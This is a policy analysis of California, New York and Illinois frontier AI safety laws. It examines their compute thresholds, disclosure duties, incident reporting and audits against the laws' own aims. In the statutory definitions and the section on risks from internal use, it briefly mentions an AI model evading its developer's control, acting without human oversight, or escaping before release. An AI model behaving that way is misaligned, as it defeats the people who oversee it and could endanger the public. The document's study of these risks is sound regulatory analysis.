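# Do frontier AI safety bills achieve their stated aims through their provisions?

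## What are frontier AI safety bills, and what do they say they are for?

Frontier AI safety bills are proposed or enacted laws meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. They mainly require the companies that train those models to write down how they handle the gravest risks and to tell the public and the state about them. Three American states have enacted one: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Congress has passed nothing comparable. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will offer them in all three states.

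### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

In everyday use, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models, like the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawmakers needed something they could measure, so they chose the amount of computing used in training. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that help determine how it turns an input into an output, to improve its outputs. A training operation is one step of the arithmetic this takes, such as a single multiplication. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all set their compute threshold at more than 10^26 operations, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

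Senate Bill (SB) 1047, the California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would also have regulated large computing clusters, with the cutoff set at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

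The computing total also includes work done after the first training run. According to the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this covers fine-tuning (further training on additional data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and any other material change the developer makes to an earlier model. The model must also be a foundation model, meaning that it was trained on a broad data set, is designed for general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. The law would therefore not cover a system that only forecasts the weather, however much computing was used to train it.

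A company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the serious duties apply only to large frontier developers.

SB 53 has the definition of catastrophic risk that the other two states went on to use. It combines a scale with a list of causes. To be large enough, a single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage or losses of over $1 billion. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

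- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and the developer has to contribute materially to the harm by developing, storing, using or releasing the model. SB 53 excludes information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

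SB 1047 instead used the term "critical harm", which included "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage. The damage threshold was lower than SB 53's, but the casualty threshold was vaguer because the bill set no number for "mass casualties". SB 1047 also had a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity, which SB 53 lacks.

### The bills and where they stand

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harm and to be able to shut down their models.

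Exactly one year after that veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. It has been in force since January 1, 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a transparency report on each new model when they release it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

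New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, but only after lawmakers agreed to chapter amendments, a second bill making changes she wanted. She signed that bill on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the original article with a new one. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the new version follows SB 53 closely, with a few important differences.

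Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but large frontier developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish a safety framework and start hiring an outside auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audit as the main requirement missing from California's and New York's laws.

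At the federal level there are only proposals. The most important one for the states is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework and, for three years, preempt (override) state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. As of December 2026 nobody had formally introduced the draft, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

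California lawmakers introduced several new bills on December 7, 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed and endorsed two of them in *RTFB*. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27 would limit how much computing power developers can devote to AI research and development, which goes much further than anything in the enacted laws.

### What the bills are for

A bill's purpose can appear in its title, in its findings (declarations that legislators place before the rules) or in what its backers say about it. SB 1047 has four findings, SB 53 has sixteen, the amended RAISE Act has ten, and SB 315 has none. The stated aims are of four kinds: preventing catastrophe, producing evidence for later policy, holding developers to their promises, and protecting innovation.

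SB 1047 aimed mainly to prevent severe harms from AI. Its findings warn that future AI, unless "properly subject to human controls", could help people create weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons, and they say the state has an essential role in "avoiding the most severe risks". When the bill was heard in April 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) summarized it as requiring developers to adopt safeguards "to prevent critical harms". SB 53's findings express the same worry. They list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and describe catastrophic risk as something "which this act aims to address". New York's legislators also warned of catastrophic risks but left out the examples.

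SB 53 has much more on evidence. California's legislators wanted "a robust and transparent evidence environment" and a law that would keep up with the newest AI research and warn officials and the public of any serious risks that research revealed. They expected to use what they learned, so the law is partly a way to find out what the next law should contain. In one finding, they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous later, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

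Most of New York's findings are copied from California's, with some edits. In California's, prompt incident reports are supposed to let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The matching sentence in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) has only "monitor effectively". In the last finding, California's legislature declared its intent to create more transparency, "but" added that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. New York made a smaller change here, replacing "but" with "and". One conjunction is weak evidence, but California's wording reads more like an admission that disclosure is not enough.

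The third aim is to hold developers to their promises. SB 53's findings acknowledge that the big AI companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but state that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The bill therefore requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Hochul stressed the same aim when she signed the final RAISE Act. Davis Polk, another law firm, quotes her on "holding the biggest developers accountable for their safety and transparency protocols". The aim is limited, since a company can meet it by keeping weak promises.

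Innovation is another stated aim. SB 1047 had the word in its title, and all three sets of findings open by declaring that their state is "leading the world" in AI, then list the technology's benefits. New York's list includes wildfire forecasting, evidently carried over from California. SB 53 adds a more specific commitment to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York's findings omit this, but the bill's $500 million revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heavier duties anyway. Both California bills also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to widen access to the computing power that AI research needs. Both plans depended on the legislature funding them.

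The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has no findings and no clause setting out its purposes, although it requires the state's emergency management agency to report every year on developments "relevant to the purposes of this Act". Its title refers to "safety measures", and the governor said that the law made Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports. These cover safety and innovation only in very general terms. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly did have findings, including California's sentence about transparency and due care, but they are not in SB 315. The act's rules suggest that its purpose is to check that developers do what they claim, because that would best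 explain the annual audit.

### Prevention first or transparency first

Wiener wrote both California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, and both address the same fear, but they differ on what a law should do about it. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. An official analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as an effort to implement the group's recommendations, "much narrower than its predecessor", with "transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". The bill's findings also credit the group with "sound principles".

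In July 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, a California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans. It only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

Under SB 1047, a developer could not release a covered model, or use it beyond training and testing, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Before training a model, the developer needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. These are substantive duties, meaning duties to reduce risk to some level. SB 53 has no such ban and no general duty of reasonable care. It mainly requires developers to publish and report information, and to follow the frameworks they write for themselves.

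Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it gives real help to people who want to make a biological weapon. The company's framework allows release with some modest safeguards, so the company adds them, publishes an honest summary of the test results and releases the model. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release, arguing that the risk was unreasonable. The company appears, however, to have met every requirement of SB 53. Its summary serves that law's purpose by informing the public and the legislature of the danger, but does not remove that danger.

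So it would be unfair to fault SB 53 for not preventing what only SB 1047 tried to forbid, or to call SB 53 the better law because developers find it easier to obey. SB 53 still aims to prevent harm, through transparency that is supposed to inform officials, keep the public watchful and put companies' reputations at stake. Evaluating it means asking whether it produces the information and whether that information makes anyone safer. SB 1047 never took effect, so the comparable question is whether its ban and its duty of care would have worked.

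The table compares the final texts of the four state bills. For New York, that is the amended version, whose penalties and exemptions appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. SB 1047 would have capped penalties at a share of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For the cheapest model that met the bill's main test, one costing just over $100 million, the cap would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

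| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, in force 2026) | RAISE Act (New York, effective 2027) | SB 315 (Illinois, effective 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, and some costly fine-tuned versions; no revenue test | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds as SB 53; exempts academic research at accredited New York universities | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
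| **Safety framework** | Written protocol before training starts, designed to meet a duty of reasonable care; redacted copy public | Large developers publish their own framework and must follow it | Same as SB 53, but the framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail" | Same as SB 53, from January 1, 2028 |
| **Incident reporting deadline** | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
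| **Independent audit** | Every year from January 1, 2026 | None | None | Every year from January 1, 2028, for large developers |
| **Maximum civil penalty for developers' main violations** | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations, where the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

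## How can a bill be tested against its own aims?

A safety law can fail because companies disobey it, or because they obey it and the danger stays the same. To judge how likely either is, a reader can take one provision at a time and trace how it gets from the words of the bill to a lower risk. Six questions cover the route:

1. Whom does the provision cover? It has to reach the companies and models that could do the harm.
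2. What must those companies do? Describing an approach is much easier than achieving a result.
3. What triggers the duty? A report that comes due after a disaster cannot help prevent it.
4. Who can see whether the companies did it?
5. What happens to them if they did not?
6. Why would doing it make anyone safer?

One bad answer is enough to defeat the provision. A duty on the wrong companies prevents nothing, however strictly the state enforces it. A duty that nobody can check will work only on companies that wanted to comply anyway, which were never the main worry. Small weaknesses also add up. If each of the six links independently had an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold only about 26% of the time.

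In practice, the links are not independent, and one clause can compensate for another's failure. For example, an employee with whistleblower protection may reveal a breach that outsiders would have missed. So when a clause fails, it is worth checking whether another part of the bill makes up for it.

### A worked example: risks from internal use

AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it. If that model could escape its developer's control, the danger begins before the public knows the model exists. SB 53 therefore requires a developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The statutory text in AGORA is enough to answer the six questions about this clause.

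The clause covers large frontier developers, so it applies to the richest AI companies but not to a smaller one with an equally dangerous model. It is less clear what these developers must do, because the act sets no method for the assessment, and a company that never makes one appears to have nothing to summarize. Another clause helps by requiring the company to describe in its safety framework how it approaches assessing and managing these risks, and then to comply with that framework.

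Companies must file summaries every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. So a company that found an alarming capability the day after filing could wait until the next summary to report it, unless the discovery also counted as a critical safety incident.

Very few people can see the internal-use summaries. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The act lets the state forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the provision allowing this does not mention the summaries. The office's annual report does not have to cover them either. In July 2025, the bill would still have required companies to publish the internal-use assessments on their websites, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and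 Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

A company that sends no summary, or a materially false one, risks a penalty of up to $1 million if the attorney general sues. False statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. But an official who has only the summary will struggle to tell whether it is false.

The act gives the office no power to order a company to change anything, so the clause could lower the risk only indirectly. A company might take more care because it knows an official will read its summary, and the office might prepare better for an emergency. Both effects are plausible but not assured. The clause could therefore do some good as a private warning to emergency officials, but it does very little for the aim, stated in the act's findings, to "alert policymakers and the public" to serious risks. A provision can meet one stated aim and fail another, so a test should specify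 which aim it is assessing.

Many of SB 53's other duties result in a public document, and for those the sixth question has a standard answer. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay critical of the act, explains that publicity is supposed to change behavior by leading investors and customers to desert companies whose disclosures look bad, and shareholders to demand reform. The essay is skeptical that this will work for frontier AI, since financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that a large problem can persist despite disclosure, but not that disclosure made no difference, because nobody can observe how bad the crash or the obesity rate would have been without it.

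### The effectiveness test

Researchers who study legislation have a more general version of this exercise. *The "effectiveness test" as a tool for law reform* (Mousmouti, 2014) draws on the work of legislative drafting scholar Helen Xanthaki and defines effectiveness as the extent to which a law can do its intended job. The test's four steps are to check whether the law's purpose is clear, whether its rules suit that purpose, whether there will be enough information to measure the results, and how the law fits with other laws. The six questions are a detailed way to carry out the second step.

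Mousmouti's examples are mostly about rules that ignored local facts. Mozambique has few earthquakes, but its building code dates from an eighteenth-century earthquake in Portugal and requires materials that most Mozambicans cannot afford. A draft planning law in Uganda would have needed another 20,000 civil servants. Mousmouti's later article, *Making Legislative Effectiveness an Operational Concept* (2018), argues that effectiveness has to be a concern from the early stages of lawmaking.

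SB 53 does fairly well at stating its purpose, because it includes findings, and at providing information, because it requires annual reports to the legislature about incidents and whistleblower complaints, starting in 2027. Illinois's SB 315 does poorly on the first criterion because it has no purpose clause. A bill's fit with other laws is easy to overlook. California now has two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither requires a developer to undergo an audit.

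Mousmouti describes the test as neutral because it judges a law against the lawmakers' own objectives. Relying on those objectives is also the test's biggest weakness, since a bill can pass the test by promising very little. A fair verdict has to consider how much the bill promised as well as how much its provisions deliver.

Where the text of a bill leaves its purpose unclear, Mousmouti's method allows the use of explanatory documents outside it. In California, the most useful are the analyses that legislative staff prepare for hearings and votes. They explain how a bill should work, estimate its costs and set out the arguments on both sides. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and could not do the work without new funding. A reader would not learn of this funding problem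 from the statute alone, and it is the kind of problem that the Ugandan drafters missed.

Legislators' statements can also show how they expected a bill to work. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that heard SB 53, as saying that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", which they must then publish and follow. Companies that write their own rules are therefore doing what she expected, not exploiting a loophole.

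But analyses of a bill can lag behind its amendments. The Assembly amended SB 53 heavily in September 2025, and its privacy committee heard the bill again on September 11, with two witnesses per side and two minutes for each (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The Senate's analysis, dated the next day, still quotes Wiener's office saying that companies would report incidents to the attorney general, although the amended bill gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services. It also quotes an industry group attacking a $100 million threshold for computing costs that is not in the final act. Even the estimate of eight staff seems to be based on the Department of Justice reviewing incident reports.

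The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more careful. In its September analysis, it listed thirteen ways the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and warned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions. Such documents are good evidence of what legislators wanted from a clause, but only the final text determines what the clause requires.

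### Why a quiet year proves little

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a poor test of a bill. Incidents on the scale that SB 53 targets are rare, so their absence is very little evidence about whether the law works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of one is 2% a year under a useless law and 1% under a law that works. A year without a catastrophe is then 98% likely if the law is useless and 99% likely if it works, so someone who thought both possibilities equally likely should barely change their mind. Over ten years, the chances of seeing no catastrophe are 82% and 90%, so even after a decade without one, that person should be only about 53% confident that the law works.

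A catastrophe would be more informative, but still not decisive. With the same numbers, one in the first year should lower that person's confidence from 50% to 33%, because a catastrophe could still happen under a law that halves the risk. There is also no good comparison group, because developers generally offer the same models across the country. If California's law makes a model safer, people in states without such a law benefit too.

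Evaluators therefore have to use signs that appear sooner. Disclosures are the easiest to count, but the number online in 2026 overstates what the act achieved, because the major developers had published safety frameworks before it. Counting only the information that companies did not disclose before the act would be better.

Incident reports are harder to interpret. If the state receives none, it may be that nothing went wrong, that the legal definition is too narrow, or that companies kept quiet. A rising number could mean that models are getting more dangerous or that companies are reporting more honestly. It would help to compare the official count with incidents that became public in some other way. That will not be easy in California, where annual incident reports will contain only anonymized and aggregated information.

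Changes in company practice are the best sign that a bill is working, because they are closest to the harm it aims to prevent. A company might delay a release, bring in outside testers or guard its model weights more tightly. But it is hard to know whether the law caused the change. The evidence that it did would be stronger if the companies that had done least before January 2026 changed most.

Court cases show that somebody is checking compliance. A lack of cases could mean that nobody is checking or that everyone is obeying the law. It becomes worrying when there is public evidence of a violation and the attorney general does nothing.

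SB 53's aim of informing later policy needs a separate test, which is whether officials use what they learn. California has moved toward stricter rules. In September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting, as Moses describes. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. SB 53's supporters wanted evidence to come before rules, and this looks like that sequence. But SB 53 achieved its aim here only if information gathered under it helped to prompt the new proposals. It may have, since the state can pass confidential incident reports to the governor, but outsiders have no way to tell.

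### How the yardstick shapes the verdict

Published assessments of SB 53 often measure it against something other than its own aims. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares several state bills with the European Union's AI Act and with companies' voluntary frameworks. This helps show which rules are stricter, but the strictest of several weak laws could still miss its aims. Three other assessments reach quite different verdicts on SB 53, mostly because they use different criteria.

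Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates the act, SB 53, from 0 to 3 on each of ten principles for governing AI. SB 53 scores 2 ("partial") on security, transparency and cooperation. It scores 1 ("vague") on safety, accountability, governance, reliability and human-centered design, and 0 ("absent") on data stewardship and explainability. The analysis concludes that the act is "foundational but limited" and that disclosure does not adequately address catastrophic risk.

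Without its two zeros, SB 53's average rises only from 1.1 to about 1.4, which is still between vague and partial. Leaving them out allows for the objection that the act never set out to do some of these things. Data stewardship, for example, includes the origin and ownership of training data, which the act's findings do not mention.

A better complaint is that none of the ten principles gives credit for sparing smaller companies, which was one of the act's aims, so the act could only lose points when the legislature left out a rule to keep burdens low. The scores are also rather imprecise. The essay on California's "disclosure gambit" uses the same framework but covers only four principles, giving SB 53 an average of 1.75 out of 5. It awards one point for data stewardship while saying that the act does not engage with that principle, perhaps because one is the lowest mark available.

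In a November 2025 brief, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considered whether SB 53 would make a good federal law. It called the act "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". ARI argued that SB 53 lacks a systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, standards for what they must commit to, the flexibility to keep up with the technology and a mechanism for responding to an emergency.

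Some of these criticisms would apply to any law meant to prevent catastrophe. If commitments can be weak and nobody verifies them, Californians have as much reason to worry as anyone else. The criticism about updating doesn't show that SB 53 fails in California, because ARI itself says that the state's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could probably amend the act if necessary, whereas Congress might take years. The brief's comparison with New York's RAISE Act is also out of date. It recommends that act as a stronger alternative because the version the legislature had passed required reasonable safeguards, but the final act closely follows SB 53.

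Of the three, *Trust but Verify* (2026) is the most favorable and comes closest to using the act's own aims. The report, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, begins with an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 should ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence about risks and letting the government verify what they say. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* similarly describes the act as an attempt to create the information that future policy will need.

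Judged this way, SB 53 is "a critical first step", according to the Carnegie paper. The paper still calls for California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Some of these authors are assessing an approach they helped design. Singer, Ian Klaus and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar all worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which first outlined it. Soon after the act passed, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called it a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. The Carnegie report also discloses that one author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and that Cuéllar has joined Anthropic. Their arguments may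 still be right, but their praise is weaker evidence than a skeptic's would be.

How much the lack of a mandatory audit matters depends on the standard used to judge the act. The Stanford analysis gives it as one reason for a low score on accountability, and ARI gives it as a reason not to copy the act nationally. The Carnegie analysis is the most generous, treating verification as something that California can build up over time. That view fits poorly with the 2025 California report, which said that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary. If the aim is to trust companies but verify their claims, a law that requires no outside check relies much more on trust than on verification.

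## Do the definitions cover the models and companies that carry the risk?

SB 53 covers the biggest AI companies, but not all of their most capable models. The California legislature set the threshold at 10^26 training operations to identify frontier models. In 2026, Anthropic advanced the frontier with some models trained with fewer operations. The company still has duties under the act, but few of them apply to models below the threshold.

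### Ways to draw the line

Legislators can't name dangerous models that don't exist yet, so they need a measurable proxy for danger. They usually choose the number of operations used to train a model. More computing has generally made models more capable, developers can estimate the total before they start, and few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. A developer can stay under such a threshold by getting the same capability from fewer operations, with better data or training methods. It can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which often improves the answers without adding to the training total.

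SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. This spares universities and startups, whose budgets are far smaller. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger and larger training runs. If prices fell by 30%, a developer could use about 1.4 times as many operations before reaching $100 million. SB 1047 priced training at the average market rate for cloud computing, so companies couldn't claim a lower cost because they owned their chips.

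SB 53 applies a revenue test, set at more than $500 million a year, and New York later switched to the same test. A company that large can afford compliance staff, and its accounts already show its revenue. The test counts affiliates' revenue, which prevents a rich parent company from staying under the threshold by putting its AI lab in a subsidiary with no sales. It would still miss a well-funded lab with little revenue.

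The first RAISE Act also covered distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains much of the larger one's ability at lower cost. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. This would have covered a big company's own smaller models, but it would have done little about companies that distilled a rival's model, because the act's duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models. A company that spent only $6 million distilling a rival's model would have had no duties under the act, even though the result counted as a frontier model.

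SB 53 has no distillation clause. Its count of computing operations includes those used for changes a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but a distilled model is often a new model, so the operations used for the larger model probably don't count toward the distilled model's total.

### What counts toward 10^26

The count of training operations is cumulative, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, so a company cannot avoid the definition by splitting training into stages. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then applies another 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model even though neither stage would have qualified by itself. If the company later fine-tunes that model, the count for the upgraded version starts at 1.1 × 10^26.

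Splitting a model's training between companies might avoid the reporting requirements. Under the text in AGORA, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. This sensibly excludes a startup that makes small changes to another company's very large model. But if one company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and publishes its weights, and another company adds 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.4 × 10^26, although neither company has used 10^26. On the most natural reading, this is a frontier model without a frontier developer, so nobody has to report on it.

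SB 1047 would have dealt with part of this problem. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become responsible for the new version. SB 53 would leave out such a developer unless its own training reached the full threshold.

### A covered company can have uncovered models

A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single frontier model, but nearly all of its duties apply only to its frontier models. It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and, if it is a large frontier developer, a safety framework for its frontier models. It must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, while reports about its other models are "encouraged, but not required". The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models. A model trained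 with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, so under the act it would not pose a catastrophic risk even if it could help somebody build a biological weapon.

Smaller models could still be covered in one way, through the duty of large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company writes a framework that covers everything it releases, the attorney general could argue that the company has to keep its promises about the smaller models too. The company could avoid this by narrowing the framework, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

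### The threshold against the evidence of 2026

The best evidence about the threshold comes from Anthropic, a company it is supposed to cover. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The figure therefore seems to measure roughly what SB 53 measures, which would put these models below the law's threshold.

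Kaplan's disclosure did not name the models. Replying to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold, that Opus 5.5 probably is too, and that several earlier Opus models are below it. If so, SB 53 covers the strongest Claude models but misses some that were nearly as strong. Nesov also guessed that matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations with the best methods of 2026. These guesses suggest that the threshold is becoming outdated but is not yet useless.

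The compute threshold in SB 53 still covers the largest training runs. The research group Epoch AI, whose estimates Our World in Data publishes, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations to train, the highest figure for any model and more than nine times the threshold. But two frontier companies with comparable products can have different legal duties because one trains its models more efficiently. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 for regulating models by size, and SB 53, which he signed, has the same weakness.

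Outsiders also struggle to tell which models the law covers. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models, according to Our World in Data. Kaplan added that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high, so anyone relying on them may have thought that SB 53 covered more Claude models than it did. The act does not fix this, because a transparency report must list the languages a model supports but not the number of operations used to train it, which determines whether the developer must publish one.

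### How fast does 10^26 go out of date?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI, the researchers put models' abilities on a common scale, then combined the trend with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

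At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take a sixth as many next year, or about 1.7 × 10^25, and about 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. If a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations were the first to give real help with making a dangerous virus, its developer would have to report on it under SB 53. Within a year, other companies could match it with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and they would not have to report on their versions because those would fall below the threshold.

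The sixfold figure may be too high for this purpose. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a technique quadruples efficiency at 10^25 operations but adds only 10% at 10^20. Progress measured on the largest runs may therefore exaggerate how quickly a small run can catch up.

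In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured progress by training models, with up to 10^19 operations, on the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This rate is probably too low for frontier companies, because the experiments were ten million times smaller than a run at the threshold, used only public methods, and left out reinforcement learning, a major recent source of progress.

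The table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that needs 10^26 today, at each of these rates.

| | Sixfold a year | 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| **After one year** | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| **After two years** | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| **After three years** | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Even at the slow rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would fall well below the threshold within a year. The rate does affect how long a new threshold would last. Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that lawmakers cut the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its present level, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). Efficiency gains would offset a tenfold cut in about 15 months at the fast rate and in a little over three and a half years at the slow one.

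SB 1047's first draft, from February 2024, also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This rule would still have covered equally capable models as training became more efficient and needed fewer operations. But developers would have had to predict a model's test scores before training it, and two companies could have disagreed in good faith about whether the same model qualified. Later drafts left the rule out.

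### Who else falls outside

Cheap open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the clearest case of models that SB 53's definition misses. They were already far below its threshold of 10^26 operations when legislators were writing the bill. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (chunks of text), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. A threshold of 10^25 would not have covered it either.

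Open weights also make a developer's safeguards less useful, because users can retrain the model to ignore them. SB 53's definitions don't exempt foreign companies, but a state attorney general would have trouble collecting a penalty from one with no American assets. California can't fix these problems by changing a numerical threshold. At best, SB 53 can give officials early warning about American models, which may help them prepare for what cheaper models will be able to do a year or two later.

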